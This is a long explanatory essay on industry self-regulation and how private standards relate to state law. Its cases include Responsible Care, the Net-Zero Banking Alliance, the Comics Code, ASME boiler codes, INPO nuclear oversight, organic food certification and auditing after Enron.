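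Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, covering matters such as emergency plans, worker safety and pollution. The codes specified what firms had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed itself once a year and submitted a form signed by its chief executive. One board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

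In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care had become cleaner. They used emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and the rest served as the comparison group. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

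A tonne of one chemical can be far worse than a tonne of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity:

E = Σ w<sub>c</sub> × e<sub>c</sub>

Here e<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that a facility released in a year. The weight w<sub>c</sub> is 1 divided by the size of spill that federal law requires firms to report. That threshold is 1 pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated E\*, the emissions to expect from a facility of the same size making the same kind of product in the same year, and took the difference:

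Relative emissions = E − E\*

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than its peers. Each firm's score is the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size, so a company does not score worse just for being big or for making something that is always dirty to produce.

Responsible Care members scored worse than non-members. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, and they worked in dirtier parts of the industry. In the simpler regressions, they also reduced their relative emissions more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms. It may have slowed them down, but the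 evidence for that is weaker.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in these years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before the code existed. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the firms outside it.

One explanation is that these regimes lack penalties. If an association cannot keep bad performers out, those firms have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like the other members (adverse selection). A member whose work nobody checks can also sign the form without doing what it requires (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since firms that did nothing to improve the industry's reputation also benefit when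 it improves.

The evidence that poor performers join for cover is limited. Responsible Care was a new duty for members of an existing association, and many dirty firms already belonged to it. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed in after 1990 or that clean ones left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse than they were. Moral hazard fits the record better, because dirty firms already in the association gained a badge and had little reason to change.

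### What happened when auditors arrived

The industry resisted these findings at first and then acted on them. According to King's essay *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline firms that fell short. In October 2002 an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Outside certification became compulsory in 2005.

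Responsible Care is a rare natural experiment because it had no independent check until a known date, and non-members can serve as a comparison. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, accounted for firms choosing whether to belong, and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

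These null results deserve some caution. An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that certification had reduced emissions, so the finding has depended on the statistical method. Serious accidents are also rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. King takes a more favorable view in his essay for Tuck School of Business, citing a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak. It found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that article can hardly have measured the effect of a requirement that began the same year.

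A likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors checked whether a firm had the right management system, and a firm can have an excellent system but modest goals. In the ten-firm example, audits make members pay the full cost of meeting the standard, but that cost is low if the standard requires little.

Responsible Care is still running after more than 35 years. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that auditors visit nearly 1,200 member facilities and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so we cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the programme. This is the clearest case of weak institutionalisation. Nearly all the large firms belong, and the offices and auditors are in place, but nobody has shown that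 the rules make members cleaner than they would otherwise be.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A regime with wide membership can also disappear within a year. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the backing of the UN Environment Programme. Each promised to bring the emissions from its lending and investment to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 consistent with keeping global warming to 1.5°C, and to publish its progress every year. At its height the alliance had more than 140 members, including the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

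The first loosening came early, in October 2022, when the wider coalition of financial alliances stopped requiring members to meet the criteria of the UN's Race to Zero campaign. The campaign had tightened its language on phasing out fossil fuels that year, and several American banks had reportedly threatened to leave the alliance because they feared being sued.

The same month, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from six large American banks about their membership. They argued that competitors who agree to restrict lending to an industry may be breaking antitrust law. Texas also examined whether membership amounted to a boycott of energy companies, a finding that could have shut the banks out of the state's public bond business. No court ruled that the alliance was illegal, but the prospect of years of investigation was probably enough to make a bank's lawyers wary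 of membership.

Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made membership politically riskier. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, and Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by 7 January 2025. The big Canadian banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks left in the spring.

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the alliance's central rule, so that targets no longer had to match the 1.5°C path. The American banks did not return, and Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left because the rules had become too weak. HSBC left in July, followed by Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance suspended its activities at the end of August, and on 3 October 2025 it announced that its members had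 voted to close it. Its guidance on setting targets remains available.

How much the alliance's collapse harmed the climate is uncertain. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared the lending of banks in Europe with and without climate commitments. Members did not cut their lending to polluting sectors any more than other banks did. The banks most likely to join were the largest and those that already lent most to polluting industries, which resembles the pattern in Responsible Care. Some members may have needed more time to change their loan books, but this evidence suggests the alliance was weak before it collapsed.

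### The Comics Code

The American comic-book industry wrote its own rules in 1954. A psychiatrist, Fredric Wertham, had blamed comics for juvenile crime, a Senate subcommittee had held hearings, and publishers feared censorship. Their new trade association banned zombies and vampires, forbade the words "horror" and "terror" in titles and required good to triumph over evil. Publishers sent their pages to a review office before printing, and an approved comic carried a seal on its cover.

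The Comics Code was voluntary in name only for most publishers. Amy Kiste Nyberg's *Seal of Approval* (1998) traces its power to the wholesalers who supplied newsstands, many of whom refused to handle comics without the seal. EC Comics, the best-known publisher of horror, gave up its horror and crime titles within months. Dell, then the largest publisher, stayed out and kept selling because parents and wholesalers already trusted its Disney comics.

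In 1971, Marvel became the first major member to break the Code openly. At the request of a federal health department, it wrote a Spider-Man story that warned against drugs. The Code banned any mention of drugs, so the reviewers refused the seal, and Marvel published the story without it. The issues sold normally. The association then relaxed the Code on drugs and on some kinds of horror.

A new way of selling comics finally made the seal irrelevant. In the 1970s specialist shops began to buy directly from publishers, without the right to return unsold copies. Their customers were older, and the shops did not care about the seal. By the 1980s publishers could make money on comics that no newsstand would have accepted. Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own age ratings. DC and Archie, the last large members, dropped the seal in January 2011, though Archie had already stopped sending in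 its pages. No public body took over the work, since hardly anyone still wanted it done.

### Separating the causes of decline

The Comics Code is the clearest case of **lost market leverage**. For decades it kept its largest members and its review office while the share of comics that needed a seal shrank. By 1990, publishers had for some time been able to ignore the Code with little consequence. That was a better measure of its strength than its membership, which still looked healthy. In terms of the ten-firm example, the benefit of joining had fallen from 3 towards zero, and no change in strictness could make up for that.

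**Exit by large members** is more dramatic, but a regime can survive it. FSC suspended its certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Taylor and colleagues give this as the main reason its total certified area fell between 2013 and 2023. But FSC reports that the area grew by 7.4 per cent in 2025. Buyers still wanted the label, and wood from elsewhere could carry it. The banking alliance had no such buyers. Banks valued membership largely because other large banks belonged, so each departure made it less valuable to those that remained.

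Legal risk probably set off the banks' departures. All members had the same rules, but those most exposed to American politicians and prosecutors left first, within about a month of each other. If the climate targets had simply been too expensive, departures should have been spread more evenly across countries. Legal risk also explains why the April 2025 vote did so little good. The vote made complying less expensive, but the American banks were mainly worried about the legal risk of membership. The later exits of banks in London and Zurich are harder to attribute. By then the alliance had lost most of its influence, and a weaker commitment to climate goals may also have played a part.

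**Lost credibility** alone seems to damage a regime more slowly than the other three causes do. King and Lenox published evidence against Responsible Care in 2000, and later studies found no benefit from its audits, but the programme continued. Its members stay for the association's lobbying and contacts as well as the code, so a poor record on emissions gives them little reason to leave. Credibility matters more where outsiders supply the benefit, as retailers do for FSC.

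## How do private standards and state law come to work together?

A private regime that gets too little support from the market can sometimes get it from the law. In the ten-firm example, membership was worth 3 to each firm, so the dirtier firms stayed out of a strict standard. If the state banned sales by firms that ignored the standard, membership would be worth as much as the business itself, and nearly all the firms would join. The regime would then be a hybrid of private standards and state law. Symbiosis, as with the Gold Standard, is one kind of hybrid, and governments usually create the others through one of four legal links.

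### Citing a private code: boilers

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later. Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in a neighboring one. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, appointed a committee to write a single code, which it published in 1915.

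Committees of engineers from manufacturers, insurers, boiler users and government agencies write and revise the boiler code. A legislature or agency then requires by law that boilers meet a named edition of it, which is called incorporation by reference. An inspector, who often works for an insurance company, checks the boiler while the manufacturer builds it, and state officials can shut down a boiler that does not comply.

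The text that lawmakers adopt in this way can be very specific. For a common type of cylindrical pressure vessel, the code gives the minimum wall thickness as

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

Here P is the pressure inside, R is the inner radius, S is the allowable stress of the metal, and E is the "joint efficiency", a measure of confidence in the welds. Take a vessel with a radius of 500 millimetres, a pressure of 1 megapascal (about ten times atmospheric pressure) and steel with an allowable stress of 138 megapascals. If the maker X-rays the welds fully, E is 1 and the wall must be at least 3.6 millimetres thick. If it X-rays only samples, E falls to 0.85 and the minimum rises to 4.3 millimetres, a trade-off between inspection and steel that few legislators could have worked out.

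When a law names a specific edition of ASME's code, the government keeps control over changes to the law. If the law adopted whatever ASME published next, a private committee could change it without any official's consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, therefore reviews new editions of the code's nuclear sections and attaches conditions before adopting them. The drawback is that the law may still require an edition that engineers have already replaced.

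### Presuming compliance: toys

The European Community used to write technical details into its own laws, and ministers could spend years arguing over a single product. In 1985 they agreed to put only essential safety requirements into law and to leave the details to private standards bodies. A toy for small children goes through these steps:

1. EU law states the result it wants. Toys for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on.
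2. The European Commission asks CEN, a private European standards body, to work out the details.
3. A CEN committee writes a test. The tester puts each loose part into a small cylinder that represents a young child's throat, and a part that fits entirely inside fails.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a harmonised standard.
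5. Authorities then presume that a toy which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Following the standards remains voluntary. But under the EU's 2009 toy law, a maker that follows harmonised standards for all of a toy's risks may certify its own toy, while a maker that departs from them must pay an independent body to examine it. This gives most makers a good reason to use the standards, but a maker with a better design can still sell it. National authorities can also rebut the presumption that a toy meeting the standards complies with the law, and order a dangerous toy off the shelves even if it passed every test. The EU uses a looser version of this approach in its code of practice for AI models.

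### Approving private schemes: biofuels

A toy can be tested directly for choking hazards, but ethanol looks the same whether the sugar cane grew on old farmland or on newly cleared forest, and the field may be in Brazil. The EU faced this problem in 2009, when it set a target of 10 per cent renewable energy in transport by 2020 and expected biofuels to supply most of it. Kay and Ackrill's *Challenges in extra-territorial policy and business implementation* describes how the EU came to rely on private schemes to check farms outside its borders.

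The law excluded crops from certain kinds of land, including primary forest and wetland. It also required each biofuel to save a minimum share of greenhouse gas emissions:

Saving = (E<sub>F</sub> − E<sub>B</sub>) / E<sub>F</sub>

E<sub>F</sub> is emissions from fossil fuel, which the 2009 law put at 83.8 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. E<sub>B</sub> is emissions from growing, processing and transporting the biofuel. The first minimum saving was 35 per cent, so a biofuel could emit at most 54.5 grams per megajoule. A planned rise to 50 per cent in 2017 would lower the limit to 41.9 grams.

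A private scheme could apply to the European Commission for approval, and the Commission compared the scheme's rules with these conditions. Once it approved the scheme, the scheme's auditors could certify farms and traders. The traders kept accounts of volumes, much as sawmills do under FSC's credit system. Certified fuel counted towards the EU target and qualified for financial incentives.

By spring 2014 the Commission had approved 15 schemes, which differed a good deal. Bonsucro, a sugar cane scheme, kept its own labour and social conditions on top of the EU's requirements. Ensus, a fuel producer, had a scheme that relied on another approved scheme to check farms. Every approved scheme gave producers the same access to the EU market, so those with a choice had a reason to pick the cheapest.

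International trade law limited what the EU could require. Many members of the European Parliament wanted compulsory labour standards, but officials left them out because they feared a complaint at the World Trade Organization. For the same reason, the EU relied on financial incentives rather than banning uncertified biofuel.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, reported in 2016 that the Commission did not supervise how the schemes worked after approving them. The EU responded with a 2018 law that put the schemes' auditors under the supervision of national authorities, and the Commission added detailed auditing rules in 2022.

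### Supervising self-regulation: stockbrokers

In the United States, almost every securities firm that deals with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit with more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but the model dates from 1938, when Congress let associations of brokers regulate their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

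Suppose FINRA wants a new rule against a misleading sales practice. It files a draft with the SEC, which usually publishes the draft for comment and then decides whether it is consistent with federal law. Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check firms' records. If they find a breach, FINRA can bring a case before its own hearing panel, which may fine the broker, suspend him or bar him from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules.

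Expulsion from FINRA hurts a firm far more than expulsion from an industry code such as Responsible Care, because an expelled broker loses most of its business. Some American judges worry about a private body having this much power. When the broker Alpine Securities challenged its expulsion, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

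### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American reactor operators built a less formal hybrid. No statute requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not enforce INPO's grades, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor is a member.

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission concluded that following government rules did not guarantee safety, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

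They also had a defensive motive. The government had largely left utilities to organise and manage their plants, but the National Academies note that the NRC considered stricter regulation after the accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees found that the industry wanted to escape stricter regulation, according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission on nuclear waste. *Is self-regulation possible?* (1982) gave a respectable argument against more detailed rules, warning that they could shift responsibility for safety from the utility to the NRC.

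INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A full evaluation has typically brought 18 to 25 experts to a plant, including staff from other utilities. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, observe maintenance and drills, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal requirements. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the results at a private meeting. It makes a smaller visit about two years later and monitors the plant's data in between. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, who bring recent experience and take home ideas from other plants.

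The grades are confidential. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they know nobody will use their words against them. Members may not share the reports with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage.

One outside body, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, does get copies of INPO's reports. It is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it insures. It reviews the reports for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant, and a poor evaluation can raise a utility's premiums. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

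INPO also relies on embarrassment. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a meeting on plant evaluations that chief executives must attend, where those with poorly performing plants tell the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, then head of American Electric Power, said he always knew more about his company's two reactors than about some of its coal units. If a utility still does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership.

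INPO used this pressure at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable--But Criteria Needed* (1989), from the audit office of Congress, examined why the NRC had let the plant keep running despite a history of problems. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO had complained to the owner for years with little effect. After the NRC's order, it took its criticism to the company's directors and helped to remove the chairman and president, who left in early 1988.

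The NRC and INPO keep their work formally separate. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at the plant to check whether they had missed anything themselves, but they could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. In practice the separation was less clear. In 1982 the NRC had cut back its special team inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar work. Today the NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

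### Why did peer pressure work?

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* argues that after Three Mile Island, every utility was a hostage of the others, because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees argues that INPO built an "industrial morality" on this common fear, so that managers came to see excellence as a professional duty. Gunningham and Rees argue in an article that economists have largely ignored this kind of self-regulation because they focus on how individuals behave rather than groups.

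Rees also points to INPO's design. Its board is mostly utility executives, but it rarely overrules the staff. INPO inspects head offices as well as plants and raises its standards as the industry improves. If a plant manager resists, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive.

INPO had few members to persuade. In 2011, 26 utilities ran all 104 American reactors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Their chief executives could therefore meet in one room and know each other's records. FINRA could hardly shame the heads of 3,000 brokerages this way, which may be one reason it needs fines.

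Devanney argues instead that the utilities founded INPO when they realised that they were insuring each other. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators help to pay for a major accident at any one of them. This is doubtful as the main cause, because in 1979 an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor after an accident elsewhere, a small sum compared with the cost of a closed plant. Congress raised the limit more than tenfold in 1988, so the financial motive probably did more to sustain INPO than to create it.

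### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The industry's record improved greatly. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and that by 2010 they had run more than 90 per cent of the time for three years. Stoneturn Consultants reported that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by over 90 per cent since the accident, and that there were far fewer injuries, though the firm relied mainly on documents and could not get a meeting with INPO.

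None of these figures directly measures the risk of a meltdown. A badly maintained plant tends to break down, so long running times are a good sign, but managers can also keep a plant running by putting off repairs. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were visiting the plant.

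INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the sale of plants to larger companies had raised output by about 10 per cent.

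Severe accidents are too rare to show whether INPO made nuclear plants safer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, repeats an NRC estimate of a roughly 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. The United States has not had one since Three Mile Island, but at those odds, twenty years without one could easily have been luck. INPO probably did make plants safer, since its evaluations found specific faults and its members corrected many of them, but nobody has shown how much safer.

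### What keeps a hybrid stable?

**A credible public sanction** gives firms a reason to take the private body seriously. The NRC used its strongest sanction, a shutdown, rarely and unevenly. According to GAO, it had shut down five operating plants in 25 years and had let others with similar problems run. But a shutdown costs so much that even a small chance of one probably made executives listen to INPO.

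Kay and Ackrill disagree that hybrids need a threat of this kind. They point out that the EU's biofuel system attracted foreign growers even though the EU had no legal power over them. The EU could not compel these growers directly, but it decided which fuel counted towards its target, so a grower that lost its certificate lost that market. A public body may not need the power to punish firms, as long as it controls something they want.

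Competitors have a reason to police each other when one firm's accident can hurt them all. After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the federal government suspended deepwater drilling for every company. The official inquiry, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, recommended a body like the nuclear industry's INPO for the oil industry. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the inquiry as saying that the oil industry's reputation would "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's report, called for better government oversight and for the industry to transform its safety culture.

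The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. INPO does not lobby, and Ellis, who used to run it, lists its exclusive focus on safety among the reasons it works. Cooperation was also easier for the nuclear utilities at the start. In 1979 most of them had local monopolies and could help a neighbour without losing customers, whereas oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard their technology.

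When **the state lacks expertise**, officials have a reason to leave part of the work to private bodies. The inquiry thought no government body could know operations as deeply as the industry does. But the state still needs enough experts of its own to notice when the private body is wrong. Even after the cuts of 1982, the NRC carried out thousands of inspections a year.

The division of work can survive the friction it causes. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO once accused NRC staff of interfering in the management of plants. The NRC's chairman asked its inspector general to investigate, and INPO and the NRC both continued their work.

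### What corrupts a hybrid?

**Capture** occurs when firms steer a regulator towards their own interests. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a safety device for boilers, helped to draft a question to ASME about a design like its rival Hydrolevel's. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that handled such questions. The subcommittee's chairman sent a reply that made Hydrolevel's product look unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to win customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

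FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had a conflict of interest because it owned the Nasdaq stock market it policed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in most of the large Nasdaq stocks they studied avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to enforce its rules.

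Defenders of private standards reply that an expert committee without anyone from the industry would lack the knowledge it needs. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) accepts that capture is a weakness but argues for comparing private standards with actual government regulation, not an ideal. The comparison is fair, since firms can capture public regulators too. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". Nukewatch, an anti-nuclear group, later objected to an NRC proposal to replace some inspections with self-assessments by plants.

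Both private bodies reformed after they were caught. ASME required several people to review its answers to technical questions. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from Nasdaq and gave more board seats to people from outside the industry. These changes made it harder for one firm or group to use its influence secretly, though they did not remove that influence.

Secrecy makes such abuses harder to detect. GAO found that over two years the NRC had held back about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the utilities. Because only the NRC's notices are public, people living near the plants had less chance to learn of the problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had issued its own.

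INPO replies that staff would stop being frank if their words became public. That is plausible for interviews but weaker for grades. In 1985 an industry-led review for the utilities proposed naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. A group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader spent years trying to obtain INPO reports through the courts and lost in 1993. Stoneturn Consultants suggest that the utilities publish the findings themselves, as the owner of the Columbia plant in Washington State did after a low rating in 2010. Publishing only the grades would protect most of what staff say in confidence.

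Auditors paid by the firms they audit, as forest certifiers are, can miss outright fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. It paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system under EU law. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud only in 2010.

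Firms need not choose their own auditors, although defenders of the practice are right that somebody has to pay auditors and that auditors lose business if they lose their reputation. In a test of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In their 2013 results, these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The EU made a more modest change in 2017, when it required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

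**Paywalled law** is a problem mainly where a law cites a private text. People can visit the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's library in Maryland to read the industry codes the agency uses, but they usually have to buy copies to keep. They therefore have to travel or pay to find out what the law requires. Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work, which would otherwise need higher membership fees or public money. Several American bodies now let people read the cited texts online for free, but often restrict printing and searching.

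In 2023 an American appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, to post standards that the government had incorporated into law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the same group in a case about four harmonised standards, three of them for toys. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release the four. Neither court had to decide who would pay the standards bodies if their sales fell.

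## When does the state take over a private standard?

Engineers still write the boiler code, and the nuclear industry's INPO still sets its own standards. Organic food, by contrast, is the fullest example of state takeover. The EU and the United States both took over private organic standards that were working reasonably well, and in both places many of the people who had built those standards asked for the takeover.

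### Organic food in Europe

Small farmers developed organic methods in the first half of the twentieth century. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, private associations turned these methods into written standards with inspections and labels. The political scientist Renckens writes in *Private Governance and Public Authority* that the associations wanted to spread knowledge of an alternative to industrial farming and help farmers win recognition in the market. But each association had its own rules, so shoppers could not tell whether two products sold as organic had been grown to the same standard, or to any standard.

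Governments began to regulate organic farming in the 1980s, first in France in 1980, then in Denmark in 1987 and Spain in 1989. Renckens (2020), in *Organic Agriculture*, traces the EU regulation of 1991 to several pressures. Private bodies had tried to harmonise their standards, farmers expected EU action to open new opportunities, and the organic movement, led by its international federation, IFOAM, lobbied for a law.

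The 1991 regulation set rules for growing crops sold as organic, and a later one added livestock. Private auditors went on inspecting farms, but now checked them against the EU's rules. Previously, many associations had both written the rules and done the audits themselves. The EU gradually tightened its requirements for auditors, including those on independence.

In the early 2000s the European Commission proposed severe limits on what private organic schemes could still decide. The schemes, the wider organic movement and several important member states resisted, and the EU dropped the harshest parts. Its 2007 regulation instead made an EU organic logo compulsory and required private auditors to have accreditation.

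Stricter private labels therefore survived alongside the public one. Demeter, the label for biodynamic farming, requires farmers to convert the whole farm and forbids them to remove their cows' horns. EU law lets farmers keep part of a farm conventional, as long as it stays separate from the organic part.

### Organic food in the United States

American organic farmers also began with private certifiers, such as California Certified Organic Farmers, founded in 1973. A growing number of states then wrote their own organic laws. The differences in standards were a nuisance for anyone who combined ingredients. A company making organic soup had to persuade its certifier that the certifiers of the carrots, onions and barley had been strict enough.

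In February 1989 a television report linked Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, to cancer. Demand for organic produce jumped, and so did false claims that food was organic. Organic growers and traders pressed Congress for a single definition, and the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write one.

The Act gave the organic movement a formal role. A 15-member board of farmers, food handlers, scientists, environmentalists and others advises the department. The department may allow a synthetic substance in organic production only if the board has recommended it, but it can ignore the board's advice on most other matters.

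The department published its draft rules in December 1997. They left open whether organic farmers could use genetically modified crops, irradiation and sewage sludge, all of which the movement rejected. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile. In March 2000 it issued a new draft that banned all three practices. The final rules took full effect on 21 October 2002, twelve years after the Act.

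The old private certifiers now need USDA accreditation. They inspect each farm or factory every year and can suspend a certificate. The farmer still chooses and pays the certifier, so the conflict of interest in forest certification exists here too.

Accredited certifiers can no longer demand more than the federal rules require for their own organic seals. Farmers who want stricter rules need an additional label, such as the one from the Real Organic Project, which a group of dissatisfied farmers founded in the late 2010s. Its members must already hold the federal certificate, so the new label is a small case of symbiosis with the federal standard.

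### What the organic takeovers gained and cost

The clearest gain from state control is that "organic" has a legal meaning. Renckens argues that EU intervention raised standards in some private schemes and excluded others that were plainly fraudulent or performed poorly. A government can also negotiate with other governments, which a private association can't do. In 2012 the EU and the United States agreed to accept most of each other's organic certificates, which spared exporters a second audit.

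Legal enforcement has not eliminated organic fraud. Between 2010 and 2017 Randy Constant, a grain dealer in Missouri, sold more than $142 million of grain with false organic claims while his business was certified. The public system took years to catch him. In 2019 he received a ten-year prison sentence, whereas a private association could only have expelled him. In response to this and other cases, USDA required more of the traders who handle organic goods to be certified by March 2024.

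Sales are weaker evidence because the American organic market was already growing by about 20 per cent a year before the national rules took effect. Sales rose from about $1 billion in 1990 to more than $70 billion in 2024, by the industry's own count. In Europe, the effect of the legal definition is even harder to isolate because governments have paid farmers to convert to organic farming since the 1990s.

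The American rules forced farmers under the laxest labels to improve or stop calling their food organic. But several disputes have left those rules looser than the movement's stricter standards. Arthur Harvey, who grew blueberries in Maine, sued the department for allowing synthetic ingredients in processed organic food, and a federal appeals court agreed with him in January 2005. Food companies lobbied Congress, which amended the Act later that year to allow the ingredients. The department also certifies vegetables grown in water rather than soil, which many early organic farmers regard as contrary to the whole idea of organic farming.

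The loss of adaptability is clearer. Farmers and animal welfare groups argued for years over whether a roofed porch counts as outdoor access for organic hens. In January 2017 the department issued a rule that porches do not count, withdrew it under a new administration in 2018, and issued a replacement in 2023 that gives existing farms until 2029 to provide the outdoor space. A private association can also take years to revise a standard, as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has with its custody standard, but a national election does not usually undo the revision.

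### Company auditors after Enron

Organic farmers helped shape the law that brought their standards under state control, whereas American accountants lost control of theirs after a scandal and against the profession's wishes.

Listed companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. Before 2002 the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards. Accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years, and in a quarter of a century no large firm had failed a review. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority over company accounts but left most of the work of setting standards and reviewing firms to the profession.

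Enron, an energy trader that had hidden large debts, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other services. Around the time of the collapse, Deloitte finished its peer review of Andersen and passed the firm, which thoroughly discredited peer review.

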